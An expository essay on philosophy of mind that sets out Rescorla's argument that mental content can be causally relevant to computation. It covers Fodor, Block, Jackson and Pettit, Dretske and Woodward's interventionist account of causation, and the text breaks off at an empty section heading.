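# The Causal Relevance of Content to Computation: Rescorla's Argument and the Explanation of Machine Behaviour

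## Basic ideas about content, computation and causes

In the philosophy of mind, the problem of the causal relevance of content is whether what a thought is about helps to cause what the thinker does. For example, someone who wants water walks to the sink, while someone who wants orange juice walks to the refrigerator. If you ask the first person why she went to the sink, she will say that she wanted water, and most people would think she had named a cause of the walk.

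That answer is harder to defend if thinking is a kind of computation. On the usual view, a computer's operations depend on the form of its symbols and not on what the symbols stand for. If brains work the same way, the form of some state in the walker's head sends her to the sink, and it makes no difference that the state is about water. In *The Causal Relevance of Content to Computation*, Michael Rescorla (2012) argues that a computational theory of the mind can avoid this conclusion, but only by giving up the usual view of computation.

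### Content and its vehicle

Content is what a state represents. Philosophers usually explain it in terms of the conditions under which a state matches or fails to match the world. Rescorla's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *The Computational Theory of Mind*, describes such conditions for several kinds of state. Beliefs have truth conditions, so the belief that there is juice in the refrigerator is true if there is juice there and false otherwise. Perceptual experiences have accuracy conditions, and an experience as of a red sphere is accurate only if a red sphere is there. Desires have fulfilment conditions, so drinking water fulfils the desire to drink water, while going without thwarts it.

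Content in this sense allows for error. Smoke in a forest means fire, but only because there is no smoke there without fire, and smoke cannot be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* makes the same point with measles. If a girl's spots mean measles, she has measles, but someone can say "Colleen has measles" when Colleen is well. Thoughts can be false in the same way.

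A state can be about something that doesn't exist. Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, give the example of wanting a two-ton diamond when there has never been one. Suppose a person who wants juice walks to the refrigerator, but someone else has already finished the juice. No juice in the refrigerator can have caused her walk. If the content of her desire helps to cause the walk, it must do so as a feature of her own state, the feature of representing juice.

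The state that carries a content is its vehicle. For a printed sentence about Napoleon, the vehicle is a row of ink marks, and one can describe the marks completely without mentioning Napoleon. In a brain, the vehicle might be a pattern of neural activity. Egan, in *How to Think about Mental Content*, says that representations have both content and a physical form, which gives them causal powers. The term "vehicle" is also used in work on artificial networks. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, ask what it takes for a system to carry out a computation over "representational vehicles" inside it.

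Both sides agree that vehicles have effects. They disagree about whether a vehicle has any of its effects because of the content it carries. A cardboard sign that reads "Closed" can keep the draught out of a broken window, and it would do so just as well if it read "Open". On a shop door, the same sign turns customers away because it reads "Closed". The question is whether the desire for water is more like the sign in the window or the sign on the door.

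### A machine that adds strokes

The worry about content draws on a model of computation that the mathematician Alan Turing published in 1936. A Turing machine is an idealised device with an endless tape of squares, each blank or holding a symbol. A head scans one square at a time, and the machine is always in one of finitely many states. The current state and the scanned symbol together determine what the machine does next. A table lists, for each such pair, what to write, which way to move and which state to enter.

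The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* gives a table for adding two whole numbers. Each number appears on the tape as a row of strokes, one more than the number itself, so that zero also gets a mark. Four strokes therefore stand for 3, and five for 4. A single blank separates the two rows, and the machine starts in state A on the leftmost stroke. The table below uses strokes and blanks in place of the entry's ones and zeros.

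| State | If the square is blank | If the square holds a stroke |
|---|---|---|
| A | (does not arise) | erase it, move right, enter B |
| B | write a stroke, move right, enter C | leave it, move right, stay in B |
| C | leave it, move right, enter D | leave it, move left, stay in C |
| D | (does not arise) | erase it, move right, stop |

To add 3 and 4, the machine begins in state A by erasing the first of the four strokes that stand for 3. In B it moves right past the other three and fills the blank with a stroke, which makes one unbroken row of nine. In C the head travels back to the left end, and in D the machine erases one more stroke. This leaves eight strokes, which stand for 7.

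The table refers to strokes, blanks and directions, but not numbers. People who want the machine to do arithmetic have to interpret the marks as numbers, and they could do so in different ways. If each row stands for the number of strokes in it, the input is now 4 and 5. The machine goes through the same steps and stops with the same eight strokes, but on this interpretation it has computed one less than the sum.

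In *Bayesian Models*, an interview with 3:16, Rescorla points out that a Turing machine can operate on symbols but not on numbers themselves, so anyone who describes it as adding is already treating its symbols as representing numbers. Computation over numbers always involves representation, as does the computation by which a robot works out the layout of a room, although computation over strings of strokes need not.

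### Minds as computing systems

The computational theory of mind holds that the mind is literally a computing system. Colombo and Piccinini (2023), in *The Computational Theory of Mind*, describe it as a family of research programmes and trace it back to Thomas Hobbes, who held that reasoning is adding and subtracting. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts connected Turing's machines with the study of the mind, showing that networks of idealised neurons could perform logical operations. Hilary Putnam brought the theory into philosophy in the 1960s. Colombo (2026), in *Computational Theory of Mind*, calls it the main paradigm in cognitive science today, though a contentious one.

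Classical computational theorists of mind hold that reasoning, decision-making and other core mental processes are step-by-step operations on symbols, similar in important respects to those of a Turing machine. They do not claim that the brain has a tape or that anyone could program it, and they allow for finite memory, several operations at once and some chance in what happens next.

The best-known classical account of belief and desire is Jerry Fodor's, from *The Language of Thought* (1975). Fodor proposed that people think in a mental language, Mentalese, whose words combine into sentences much as English words do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* explains that, on this account, to believe that whales are mammals is to stand in a certain psychological relation to a Mentalese sentence with that meaning. To desire something is to stand in a different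 relation to such a sentence. Philosophers speak loosely of sentences being in a "belief box" or a "desire box" if they play the part in reasoning and action that beliefs or desires play. The person on her way to the refrigerator has a sentence meaning that she drinks orange juice in her desire box, and a sentence meaning that there is orange juice in the refrigerator in her belief box. These sentences are the vehicles of her desire and her belief, and their occurrence in her head leads her to walk to the refrigerator.

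The proposal is attractive partly because it explains why thoughts come in related groups. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, as one would expect if both thoughts use the same three Mentalese words. Fodor added, and nearly all classical theorists agree, that computation responds only to the syntax of Mentalese sentences, meaning the properties one can specify without saying what the sentences represent.

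Some useful descriptions of what a system "thinks" do not correspond to any vehicle in it. Daniel Dennett reported a programmer's complaint that a rival chess program thinks it should get its queen out early. An opponent could rely on this and chase the queen around the board, yet no symbol in the program meant that the queen should come out early. Fodor replied by distinguishing the symbols a system manipulates from the rules by which it manipulates them. A rule can be built into the system without any symbol for it. Fodor insisted on an explicit symbol only where a contentful state is itself an episode in the process that causes behaviour, as the desire for water is supposed to be.

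Neural networks compute differently, using nodes joined by weighted connections. Each node has an activation, which is a number. The input fixes the activations of the first nodes. Every later node multiplies each activation it receives by the weight of the connection, adds the results and applies a fixed function to the total, so its activation is *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …). Activation spreads to the output nodes, and a learning algorithm gradually adjusts the weights until the outputs are close to the desired ones. Nothing in the formula refers to what the weights and activations represent. Connectionists, who model the mind with such networks, often deny that networks manipulate anything like sentences. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the computational theory of mind, most of them still hold that computation is insensitive to content. In *From Computational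 Indeterminacy to the Causal Relevance of Mental Content*, Harbecke and Shagrir report that this assumption remains widespread and that some people infer from it that mental content is causally irrelevant.

### Having content, causing and explaining

Three questions are easy to confuse: whether a system's states have content, whether that content is causally relevant to what the system does, and whether mentioning that content improves an account of the system.

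Some philosophers question whether mental states have content at all. Paul Churchland wanted neuroscience to replace psychology that speaks of beliefs and desires. Daniel Dennett allows that such talk is useful for prediction but questions whether mental states really have representational properties. If they don't, they have no content that could cause anything. Stephen Stich and Hartry Field grant that mental states have content but ask what scientific psychology gains by invoking it, once psychologists can describe the mind in terms of syntax.

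Usefulness does not establish causal relevance. A falling barometer helps a sailor predict a storm but does not cause it. Talk of content might be useful in the same way, as a convenient means of picking out states whose other properties do the causing. Nor does causal relevance guarantee usefulness in explanation. In the 3:16 interview, Rescorla points out that the gears of the presses that print banknotes are in some sense part of what produces high inflation, but an economist would explain nothing by describing them. His own argument is primarily about causal relevance. He understands it in terms of interventions, on which a factor is relevant to an outcome if changing that factor is a way of changing the outcome.

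### Original and derived intentionality

Philosophers call aboutness "intentionality", a technical term that covers beliefs and perceptions as well as intentions. Maps, fuel gauges and the per cent sign have derived intentionality, which means that they have content only because the people who make and use them assign it. A system has original intentionality if its states get their content partly from its own workings and history, without an outside interpreter assigning it.

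This is close to how Rescorla draws the distinction, and he allows that evolution and causal history may contribute a great deal. Speaks (2007), in *Intentionality*, defines original intentionality as intentionality that one cannot explain in terms of other intentional phenomena. Under both definitions, a person's thought about water has original intentionality and the strokes on the tape have derived intentionality. The definitions could give different results for a system whose states get their content partly from its own workings and partly from its makers' purposes. Such a system seems to have original intentionality under Rescorla's wording, but may not under Speaks's.

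Dennett and Haugeland illustrate derived intentionality with a drinks machine that accepts American quarters. A quarter puts the machine into a certain inner state, which its owners take to mean that a genuine quarter has arrived. If a slug, a worthless disc of the right size and weight, puts it into the same state, the owners say the machine has made a mistake. Suppose someone then moves the machine to Panama. Panamanian quarter-balboas minted between 1966 and 1984 came from the same metal stock as American quarters, and a standard machine cannot tell them apart. The mechanism works as before, but in Panama the balboa is the right coin and the American quarter counts as a slug. The content that people assign to the inner state has changed because they now use the machine for a different purpose.

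Philosophers disagree about whether human thought is any different in kind. Dennett and Haugeland think the most promising approach is to deny that mental representations have original intentionality, though it is natural to suppose that they do. Fodor, Rescorla and many others believe in original intentionality. Rescorla dislikes the terminology but uses it because it is familiar. He counts human beings as examples of original intentionality and digital computers as the paradigm of derived intentionality. He sets aside really sophisticated robots, which he says might be different.

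## Why computing over symbols seems to leave content idle

Rescorla uses the term "formal-syntactic conception of computation" for the view that computation responds only to syntax. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, he traces this view to mathematical logic, especially to George Boole and Gottlob Frege.

### Rules that preserve truth without mentioning it

Frege published his *Begriffsschrift* ("concept script") in 1879. He wanted every step of a proof to follow a stated rule, so that nobody has to rely on intuition. To achieve this, a logician sets up a formal language whose expressions differ in shape and writes rules of inference that mention only the shapes. In modern notation, one rule is roughly that if one line of a proof is *A* and another is *A* → *B*, you may write *B* on a new line.

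A clerk who doesn't know what the lines mean can apply the rule by comparing marks. Suppose the two lines are "the carton is full" and "the carton is full → there is juice". The clerk checks that the marks before the arrow match the other line, then copies out the marks after it.

The rule does not refer to truth, yet it never leads from truths to a falsehood, provided that the arrow means "if … then". Logicians count *A* → *B* as false only when *A* is true and *B* is false, so if *A* and *A* → *B* are both true, *B* must be true. This holds whatever *A* and *B* are about, whether juice or Napoleon.

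The arrow's meaning affects whether the clerk's conclusion is true. If the arrow means "or", and the carton is full of paint, then "the carton is full" and "the carton is full or there is juice" are both true, but the clerk will still write down, falsely, that there is juice. The clerk follows the same procedure under either reading. People who want the procedure to preserve truth have to choose rules that suit the intended meanings.

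A computer can do the clerk's job. Rescorla notes that a well-chosen program can make a machine draw only true conclusions from true premises, or revise probabilities as required by Bayesian decision theory, the mathematical theory of belief and choice under uncertainty.

Fodor (1980), in *Methodological Solipsism Considered as a Research Strategy in Cognitive Psychology*, applied this picture to thought. He distinguished the representational theory of mind from the computational theory. The representational theory, his earlier account, treats beliefs and desires as relations to mental representations. The computational theory adds that mental processes "have access only to formal (nonsemantic) properties" of those representations. Fodor used "formal" to mean syntactic.

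Fodor thought that psychologists should study mental processes as though it made no difference what existed outside the mind. He did not accept solipsism, the doctrine that nothing exists outside one's own mind. One of his examples was a program by the computer scientist Terry Winograd that simulated a robot moving blocks. Neither the robot nor the blocks existed, so whatever the program "believed" about its blocks was false. Its computations would have been the same if the blocks had been real and the beliefs true.

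Fodor had a good reason for wanting to see the mind this way. When people reason from true beliefs, they mostly arrive at other true beliefs. Someone who believes that the juice is either on the table or in the refrigerator, and sees that it is not on the table, will conclude that it is in the refrigerator. It is hard to see how matter could do this unless something inside it already understands the thoughts. But logicians have shown that rules about syntax can preserve truth, and engineers have built machines that follow such rules. If the mind is a machine of this kind, we can explain how it reasons without supposing that it contains any causes unknown to physics.

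Fodor meant the formal-syntactic conception to help explain how content could matter causally. In a passage quoted in *Semantic Externalism and the Mechanics of Thought* (Figdor 2008), he wrote that a symbol's syntax connects its meaning with its causal powers, and that syntax might determine a symbol's effects much as a key's shape determines which locks it opens. Figdor points out that "syntax" here covers both a symbol's physical pattern and its grammatical role. The word "cat" consists of three shapes in a certain order, and it is also a noun, which can join with other words in some ways and not in others. Mental symbols would similarly have physical patterns, perhaps of neural activation, and grammatical roles. The grammatical roles explain why thoughts come in related groups, while the comparison with the key concerns the physical patterns.

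### The argument that content does nothing

A key opens a lock because of its shape. If its owner announces that from now on the key stands for Napoleon, it will open the same locks as before. The worry is that mental symbols are like keys in this respect too. We can set it out as an argument:

1. Thoughts lead to other thoughts and to behaviour by way of computations over symbols in the head.
2. These computations respond to the syntax of the symbols and never to their content.
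3. A property of a symbol helps to cause what happens next only if the computation responds to that property.
4. Therefore the content of the symbols does not help to cause other thoughts or behaviour.

The conclusion is epiphenomenalism about content, the view that thoughts have effects but not in virtue of their content. A cause has its effects in virtue of only some of its properties. In *Mental Causation and Mental Reality*, Crane gives the example of someone who burns a hand on a red-hot poker, whose heat, not its colour, causes the burn. If the argument is sound, the content of a desire is as irrelevant to what the desire causes as the poker's colour is to the burn.

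The fact that behaviour reliably follows content doesn't show that content influences behaviour. People who want water do tend to go where they think the water is, but an analogy in Rescorla's encyclopedia entry shows how one thing can predict another without influencing it. When a car drives along a road, its shadow moves in a regular way, so anyone who sees where the shadow is now can predict where it will be in a second. But the shadow's position now has no influence on its position later. If a floodlight wipes out the shadow as the car passes a gate, the shadow will be back on the far side, exactly where it would have been anyway.

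On the formal-syntactic conception, syntax seems to be like the car and content like its shadow. Suppose someone wants water, believes that there is water at the sink and forms the intention to walk there. These contents come in a sensible order, but perhaps only because syntax fixes the order of the symbols that carry them. The analogy is inexact because a shadow is separate from the car, while the content of a desire belongs to the same state as its syntax. In that respect, content is more like the poker's colour. Still, the analogy shows that things can follow one another in a stable pattern without the earlier ones influencing the later ones.

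The weak point in the argument is the phrase "respond to". Philosophers also say that computation is "sensitive" only to syntax, has "access" only to syntax, or proceeds "in virtue of" syntax, and Rescorla complains that it is not always clear what these formulations mean or whether they are equivalent. Suppose that a computation responds to a property if and only if the property makes a causal difference to it. Then premise 3 is trivial, but premise 2 asserts that content makes no difference to computation, which is what the argument was meant to establish. Suppose instead that a computation responds to a property if and only if we have to mention that property to state the rules the machine follows. Then premise 2 is easy to support, since the table for the machine that adds strokes mentions no numbers, but premise 3 is doubtful, because a property that we can leave out of the rules might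 still make a difference to what happens.

According to Figdor, defenders of the argument need to name some feature that syntax has and content lacks. It is not enough that the two are different properties, because a processor could respond to both. Harbecke and Shagrir go further, holding that content can be causally relevant even if computation is insensitive to it.

### Block on properties defined by their effects

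The best-known statement of the problem is the "Paradox of the Causal Efficacy of Content", which Ned Block described in "Can the Mind Change the World?" (1990). Three claims all seem true but seem incompatible: that the content of a thought is causally relevant to behaviour, that this content comes down to the meanings of representations in the head, and that the processors in the head are sensitive to the syntactic forms of those representations and not to their meanings.

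Figdor uses Socrates to illustrate the conflict. Socrates stayed in prison because he believed it would be unjust to break the laws of Athens, and he wanted to act justly. With different beliefs, he might have gone along with Crito's escape plan. A computational model of Socrates should explain how his beliefs kept him in prison, but it seems to rule out any role for their content.

Block also had an argument about second-order properties. To have a second-order property is to have some other property that meets a certain condition. The usual example is dormitivity, the property of having some property that causes sleep. When a patient takes a sleeping pill and falls asleep, the pill's chemistry causes the sleep. It would be odd to add that the pill's dormitivity also caused the sleep, since to call the pill dormitive is only to say that something about it causes sleep.

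Functionalists, who define mental states by their typical causes and effects, seem to be committed to treating the mind in the same way. As Beakley (2002) explains in *Is There a Problem with Mental Causation?*, Block starts with a psychological theory and replaces each of its mental terms with a variable. This leaves only the claim that there are properties with certain causal relations to one another, to what people perceive and to what they do. A very small part of that claim might be that there is a property that leads people to walk to the sink if they also have the property that seeing a sink normally produces. To want water is to have a property that plays the first of these causal roles. That property could be a pattern of neural activity in one creature and something quite different in another.

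If this is what wanting water amounts to, then "she walked to the sink because she wanted water" looks rather like "he fell asleep because he took something dormitive". The content of the desire is second-order, and the syntax of the symbol in her head caused the walk. If the content caused it too, then the walk had two complete causes, like the death of a man struck by two fatal bullets at once. This kind of double causation would have to occur every time anyone acted on a desire, and according to Beakley, Block found it unacceptable.

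The argument applies only to the effects that define a property. Dormitivity can explain why a pharmacist puts a pill on a certain shelf, because where pills are kept is not part of the definition of dormitivity. This limit helps little with desire, because the effects we most want its content to explain, such as the walk to the sink, are the ones a functionalist uses to define it.

Block also used the idea of one property "screening off" another. Beakley gives a definition that the philosopher of science Wesley Salmon took over from Hans Reichenbach. A factor *X* screens off *Y* from *Z* if

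P(*Z* | *X* and *Y*) = P(*Z* | *X*) ≠ P(*Z* | *Y*).

In words, once we know *X*, learning *Y* does not change the probability of *Z*, though learning *Y* alone would. Suppose the chance of rain on any given day is 10 per cent, but 75 per cent if the air pressure has dropped. In a working barometer the needle falls whenever the pressure does, so the chance of rain is also 75 per cent if the needle has fallen. But pushing the needle down by hand on a day of steady pressure does not make rain more likely, so the drop in pressure screens off the needle.

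It is less clear that syntax screens off content in this sense. Let *X* be the syntax of the walker's symbol, *Y* its content and *Z* the walk. If having the content is simply having some syntax of the right kind, then everyone with *X* also has *Y*, so the people with both are the same as the people with *X*. The equation on the left therefore holds automatically, whatever causes the walk. We cannot hold syntax fixed and change content, as we held the other factor fixed and moved the needle by hand. The inequality on the right may not hold. If every vehicle that can carry the desire for water sends people to the sink equally often, then P(*Z* | *Y*) equals P(*Z* | *X*), and syntax does not screen off content.

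Beakley objects that Block, like others who argue this way, never settles on an account of causation, although the dispute is about what causes what. Block considered accounts based on laws and on what would have happened otherwise, but developed neither at length. Beakley also points out that the argument should apply again one level down. Two machines can hold the same symbol in different materials, so a symbol's syntax is second-order relative to the hardware, as Block acknowledged. If being second-order is enough to make content idle, syntax is idle too. In *Do Causal Powers Drain Away?* (2003), Block later asked whether reasoning of this kind leaves any causation above the level of fundamental physics.

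### What Rescorla adds

Rescorla's encyclopedia entry builds on Block's discussion to formulate "a particularly troubling version" of the worry, directed at the classical computational theory of mind. This version is harder to escape than Block's argument about second-order properties, which troubles only those who define content by its effects. Someone who thinks that a state is about water because of its past interactions with water can accept everything Block says about sleeping pills without changing their view of content. Rescorla's version arises for anyone who says that computation is sensitive to syntax and not to meaning, whatever they think meaning is.

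The worry that content is idle does not depend on the separate objection that content cannot cause behaviour if it is fixed partly by the thinker's surroundings. Figdor observes that if processors respond only to syntax, content wholly inside the head cannot cause behaviour either.

The comparison with the shadow also raises the standard for a reply. A computational theorist may be able to fully explain why people's thoughts and actions follow the contents of their beliefs and desires, but that alone would not show that those contents influence what people think and do. Someone could explain the shadow's movements equally well, even though its earlier positions have no influence on its later ones.

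### Psychology without content

Some philosophers accepted the conclusion. Stephen Stich and Hartry Field grant that mental states have content, but they recommended that cognitive scientists describe the mind in purely syntactic terms.

We might ordinarily say that people who want water and believe there is water at the sink will go to the sink if nothing prevents them. On Stich's proposal, a psychologist would instead say that people go to the sink when a sentence of one syntactic type is in the desire box and a sentence of another type is in the belief box. If the mind is a machine driven by syntax, the second generalisation includes everything that drives it.

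Stich had his own reasons for distrusting content. He thought that our descriptions of what someone believes are vague and depend on the context and on how similar the person is to us. In *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science* (1983), he described Mrs T, an elderly woman who as a girl had been shocked by the assassination of President McKinley. Late in life she began to lose her memory. When asked what had happened to McKinley, she would still answer that he was assassinated, but she could not say whether he was dead or what an assassination was. It is hard to say whether she still believed that McKinley was assassinated. A psychologist who works with syntax doesn't need to decide, because they can say that the old sentence may still be in her belief box, with most of the sentences that used to surround it gone.

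The case of Mrs T is persuasive about borderline beliefs, but it gives us little reason to drop content everywhere. We cannot always say whether a man is bald either, and baldness still affects how quickly he gets sunburnt. Working only with syntax also raises a problem, because nobody knows whether your mental symbol for water has the same syntax as mine. If it does not, a generalisation about one syntactic type may apply to you but not to me, while the generalisation about wanting water applies to us both. That gives us a reason to keep mentioning content, but not to think that it causes anything.

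Hilary Putnam took a middle position for a time. He agreed that the scientific work should be syntactic, but thought people would still interpret one another's thoughts and words in everyday life, using methods too loose to become a science.

### Fodor's laws and their mechanisms

Fodor thought Stich had overlooked the difference between a law and the mechanism that implements it. In *Psychosemantics* (1987) he argued that the laws of psychology concern content, while the mechanisms that implement them are computational. He compared this with heredity. It is more or less a law that tall parents have tall children, but biologists describe the mechanism in terms of genes, without mentioning the parents' height. Similarly, there could be laws about content even if content did not appear in an account of mental mechanisms.

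Fodor was surely right that there can be laws about a property that the underlying mechanism does not involve. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks psychologists must talk about syntax because the machinery is syntactic. But Jacob (1993), in *Fodor, la psychologie scientifique et les attributions de croyance*, asked whether laws about content are compatible with Fodor's claim that mental processes respond only to form.

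Height is a poor example to use against epiphenomenalism. Parents' height does not cause their children's height. Parents who are short only because they went hungry in childhood pass on the same genes as if they had eaten well, and their children can grow tall. Genes influence the height of both parents and children, so the parents' height is like the earlier position of the shadow.

In other cases, the property named in the law does make a difference. Rivers wear away the outer banks of their bends. We can describe the mechanism in terms of moving water and grains of soil, but the bend still matters, because straightening the river would change the wear on that bank. Both this law and the one about parents' height have mechanisms that we can describe in other terms. We can therefore know that syntactic mechanisms implement laws about content without knowing whether content makes a difference,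 like the bend, or makes none, like the parents' height.

Fodor returned to the problem in 1990 and held that mental states interact causally in accordance with their contents, because syntactic activity implements mental activity. In his encyclopedia entry, Rescorla doubts that this is enough. He argues that as long as computation is sensitive to syntax and not to meaning, syntax alone can still seem causally relevant.

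### Jackson and Pettit's program explanations

Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit conceded more to the epiphenomenalist than Fodor did. In papers from 1988 and 1990, they distinguished causally efficacious properties, which help produce an effect, from properties that are causally relevant in a looser way. On their view, a property can be relevant if its presence ensures that some efficacious property is present. They said such a property "programs for" the effect and called an explanation that cites it a program explanation.

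Pettit's favourite illustration is a closed flask of water that cracks when the water boils. Particular molecules break the glass by striking it at a weak point. The temperature doesn't strike the glass, but water at that temperature is more or less certain to contain molecules that will break it, so we can explain the crack by saying that the water was boiling.

In the case of the walk to the sink, the idea is that many different vehicles could have carried the desire for water. Given her other beliefs, wanting water ensured that she had one of the vehicles that lead to the sink. An account of her neurons does seem to leave this out. Someone could list every signal that passed through her brain without telling us that she would still have gone to the sink if a slightly different pattern of activity had carried the desire. Jackson and Pettit can therefore explain why content is worth citing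 even when we know the syntax.

The drawback is that content produces nothing. Jackson and Pettit acknowledged this, and added that on their view the same is true of nearly everything except certain properties in fundamental physics. Beakley objects that they rule out a property as a cause once other properties completely explain the effect, but do not say what a complete explanation is. If one event could have two complete explanations, each would rule out the other.

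It is also not enough for one property to ensure the presence of another. A falling needle in a reliable barometer ensures that the pressure has dropped, and the drop in pressure helps bring on the storm, but the needle is not causally relevant to the storm. Jackson and Pettit could answer that the needle is separate from the pressure, whereas the desire for water is present in the state that sends her to the sink. That seems right, but then we are separating relevant properties from irrelevant ones by whether one property is present in another, and the idea of ensuring does not explain that relation.

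Rescorla gives content a stronger causal role than Jackson and Pettit do. In the 3:16 interview, he treats the temperature of a gas as causally relevant to its pressure in the ordinary sense, because changing the temperature is a way of changing the pressure. He does not treat temperature as a property that merely guarantees the presence of a real cause. He uses the same general account of causal relevance to defend the causal relevance of content.

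### Dretske on how the wiring came about

Fred Dretske, in *Explaining Behavior* (1988), tried to find a different role for content. He distinguished triggering causes from structuring causes. When a room cools and the furnace comes on, the drop in temperature is the triggering cause. But we can also ask why a drop in temperature turns on the furnace rather than opening the garage door or doing nothing. It does so because an electrician connected the thermostat to the furnace, and the electrician's work is the structuring cause.

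In Dretske's view, learning can do for an animal what the electrician does for the furnace. Suppose a thirsty child has an inner state that occurs when water is nearby. If moving towards the water when the state occurs brings relief, the state gradually comes to control that movement, and it does so because it indicates water. A state that occurred at random would not have led the child to water, and learning would not have connected it to the movement in the same way. So what the state indicates helps explain why it now causes the movement. Dretske took a piece of behaviour to be the whole process in which an inner state causes a movement, so he could say that content explains behaviour even though electrical and chemical properties explain the movement itself.

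Of the three replies, this one gives content the most definite causal history. It also answers part of Stich's challenge. We could learn from a complete syntactic description of the child at one moment that a certain state leads to a certain movement, but not how that connection arose.

Dretske can explain how past learning connected each desire to a particular movement, but that does not yet show that the content of a present desire makes a difference to what someone does now. Once the connection exists, the internal state will produce the movement whether or not it still has anything to do with water. Someone who learned years ago to walk to the sink goes there today because of how her brain is now, and on the formal-syntactic conception each step in the process still depends only on syntax. Yet in Rescorla's example, which concerns the present, she seems to be walking to the sink rather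 than the refrigerator because she wants water rather than orange juice.

New thoughts are also a problem for Dretske. If a friend tells the child that there is water in the green flask on the top shelf, she can act on the belief at once, although nobody has ever rewarded her for having it. Dretske could say that she learned about water, flasks and shelves separately, but he would then have to explain how the contents of these parts help to cause what she does when they occur in a new combination. It is also not obvious that learning depends on content in the full sense, since content allows for error. The child's state came to control movement because it occurred together with water on the occasions when it brought relief, and on those occasions it was not in error.

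Philosophers can accept any of these replies and still believe that computation responds only to syntax. Rescorla thinks this belief causes the problem. He tells 3:16 that it is an "ungrounded philosophical dogma", repeated in a great many articles and taught in most philosophy of mind courses, and his solution begins by rejecting it.

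## Testing causal relevance by intervention

Beakley complained that Block never settled on an account of causation. Rescorla adopts the interventionist account that the philosopher James Woodward set out in *Making Things Happen* (2003). In *Interventionist Theories of Causation in Psychological Perspective*, Woodward says that causes are potential means of manipulating their effects, which distinguishes causation from mere regular correlation.

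### What counts as an intervention

Take the barometer again, whose needle may fall by itself or because someone pushes it. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes "do" for a value that somebody or something has imposed, as opposed to one that we merely observe:

P(rain | needle low) = 0.75, but P(rain | do(needle low)) = 0.10.

Woodward's test uses the second kind of probability. *X* is causally relevant to *Y* if and only if, for some background *b* and some values *x* and *x*′,

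*Y*(do(*X* = *x*), *b*) ≠ *Y*(do(*X* = *x*′), *b*).

In words, in some circumstances setting *X* to one value would give a different *Y* from setting it to another. The background *b* consists of the other causes of *Y*, which stay the same in both cases. If *Y* is partly a matter of chance, we compare its probabilities.

Not every way of changing *X* is a fair test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives four conditions on an intervention on *X* with respect to *Y*:

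1. The intervention alone fixes the value of *X*. Someone who clamps a barometer needle stops the air pressure from moving it.
2. It does not affect *Y* by a route that bypasses *X*. Suppose a drug is useless, but patients recover faster because being given a pill raises their hopes. Handing out the pills then changes who has taken the drug, but it promotes recovery through hope and not through the drug.
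3. Nothing that causes the intervention affects *Y* by a route that bypasses *X*. If an experimenter checks the air pressure and clamps the needle low whenever the pressure is low, rain will still tend to follow low readings, even though the experimenter chose each reading freely.
4. It leaves the other causes of *Y* as they were, apart from any that lie on the path from the intervention through *X* to *Y*. The patients who take the drug must not happen to get better nursing too.

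None of the conditions refers to people. A falling branch that jammed the barometer's needle could meet them all, and many human actions would not.

We don't have to carry out the intervention. Nobody can move the moon, but physicists can work out how the tides would differ if it were further away. Woodward suggests that even a physically impossible intervention counts as possible in the relevant sense if a well-supported theory lets us describe it coherently and say what would follow. Which interventions we count as possible will matter when *X* is the content of a desire, because it is hard to see how to change that content without changing its vehicle.

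The conditions use the word "cause", so they cannot explain causation to someone who doesn't already have the concept. Woodward accepts this, but replies that his account still has consequences other philosophers reject. Some hold that a cause must be connected to its effect by a continuous physical process, as when one billiard ball hits another. Woodward's counterexample is the bacterium *E. coli*, which makes an enzyme for digesting lactose. When there is no lactose, another molecule blocks production of the enzyme, and lactose disables that molecule. No energy or force passes from the lactose to the enzyme. But adding lactose is a way to get the bacterium to make the enzyme, so it is a cause on Woodward's account, and biologists seem to agree.

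### A gas and a flagpole

Rescorla's standard physical example is a gas in a container. Suppose a rigid 25-litre tank holds one mole of gas at 300 kelvin (27 °C). The ideal gas law says that *pV* = *nRT*, where *p* is pressure, *V* volume, *n* the number of moles, *T* temperature and *R* a constant, about 8.314. The pressure is therefore

*p* = (1 × 8.314 × 300) / 0.025 ≈ 100,000 pascals,

which is roughly the pressure of the air around us. If we heat the gas to 600 kelvin, the pressure doubles to about 200,000 pascals. The volume and the amount of gas are the background, and the heater must not change either of them, for instance by letting in more gas. Temperature passes the test, and it does so even though only molecules strike the walls of the tank.

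If the tank had a lid that could slide freely, the gas would instead expand to 50 litres and the pressure would stay the same. This is why the definition requires a difference in at least one background, not in all of them.

Two effects of the same cause can also cancel out. Woodward's example is a contraceptive pill that promotes blood clots directly but also prevents pregnancy, which promotes clots too. Suppose that among 10,000 women the pill causes five clots and prevents five. Giving it to all of them would leave the total unchanged, but giving it to women who would not become pregnant even without it would reveal the clots it causes.

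The flagpole is an old counterexample to the view that we explain a fact by deriving it from a law. At night, a flagpole 10 metres tall casts a 10-metre shadow if it stands 10 metres away from a lamp that is 20 metres above the ground. Anyone who knows the length of the shadow and the position of the lamp can calculate the height of the pole, but it would be absurd to say that the pole is 10 metres tall because of its shadow.

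On Woodward's account, moving the lamp shows what is wrong. When the lamp is 20 metres from the pole, the shadow is 20 metres long, and the pole is still 10 metres tall. Cutting the pole down to 5 metres, with the lamp back where it started, shortens the shadow to about 3.3 metres. So the height of the pole is causally relevant to the length of the shadow, but not the other way round. Sawing through the pole changes both the shadow and the height, but it doesn't count as an intervention on the shadow for this test, because it changes the height directly and not by way of the shadow, which breaks the second condition.

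Woodward extends the idea from causes to explanations. To explain why the pressure is 200,000 pascals, we need to say what it depends on and how it would have differed if those things had been different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* points out that the generalisation we use can have exceptions. For example, a spring pulls back in proportion to how far we stretch it until it breaks, and we can use this rule to explain the pull even though the rule fails beyond that point. This makes the account attractive for psychology, where most generalisations have exceptions.

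### The expectation that things move slowly

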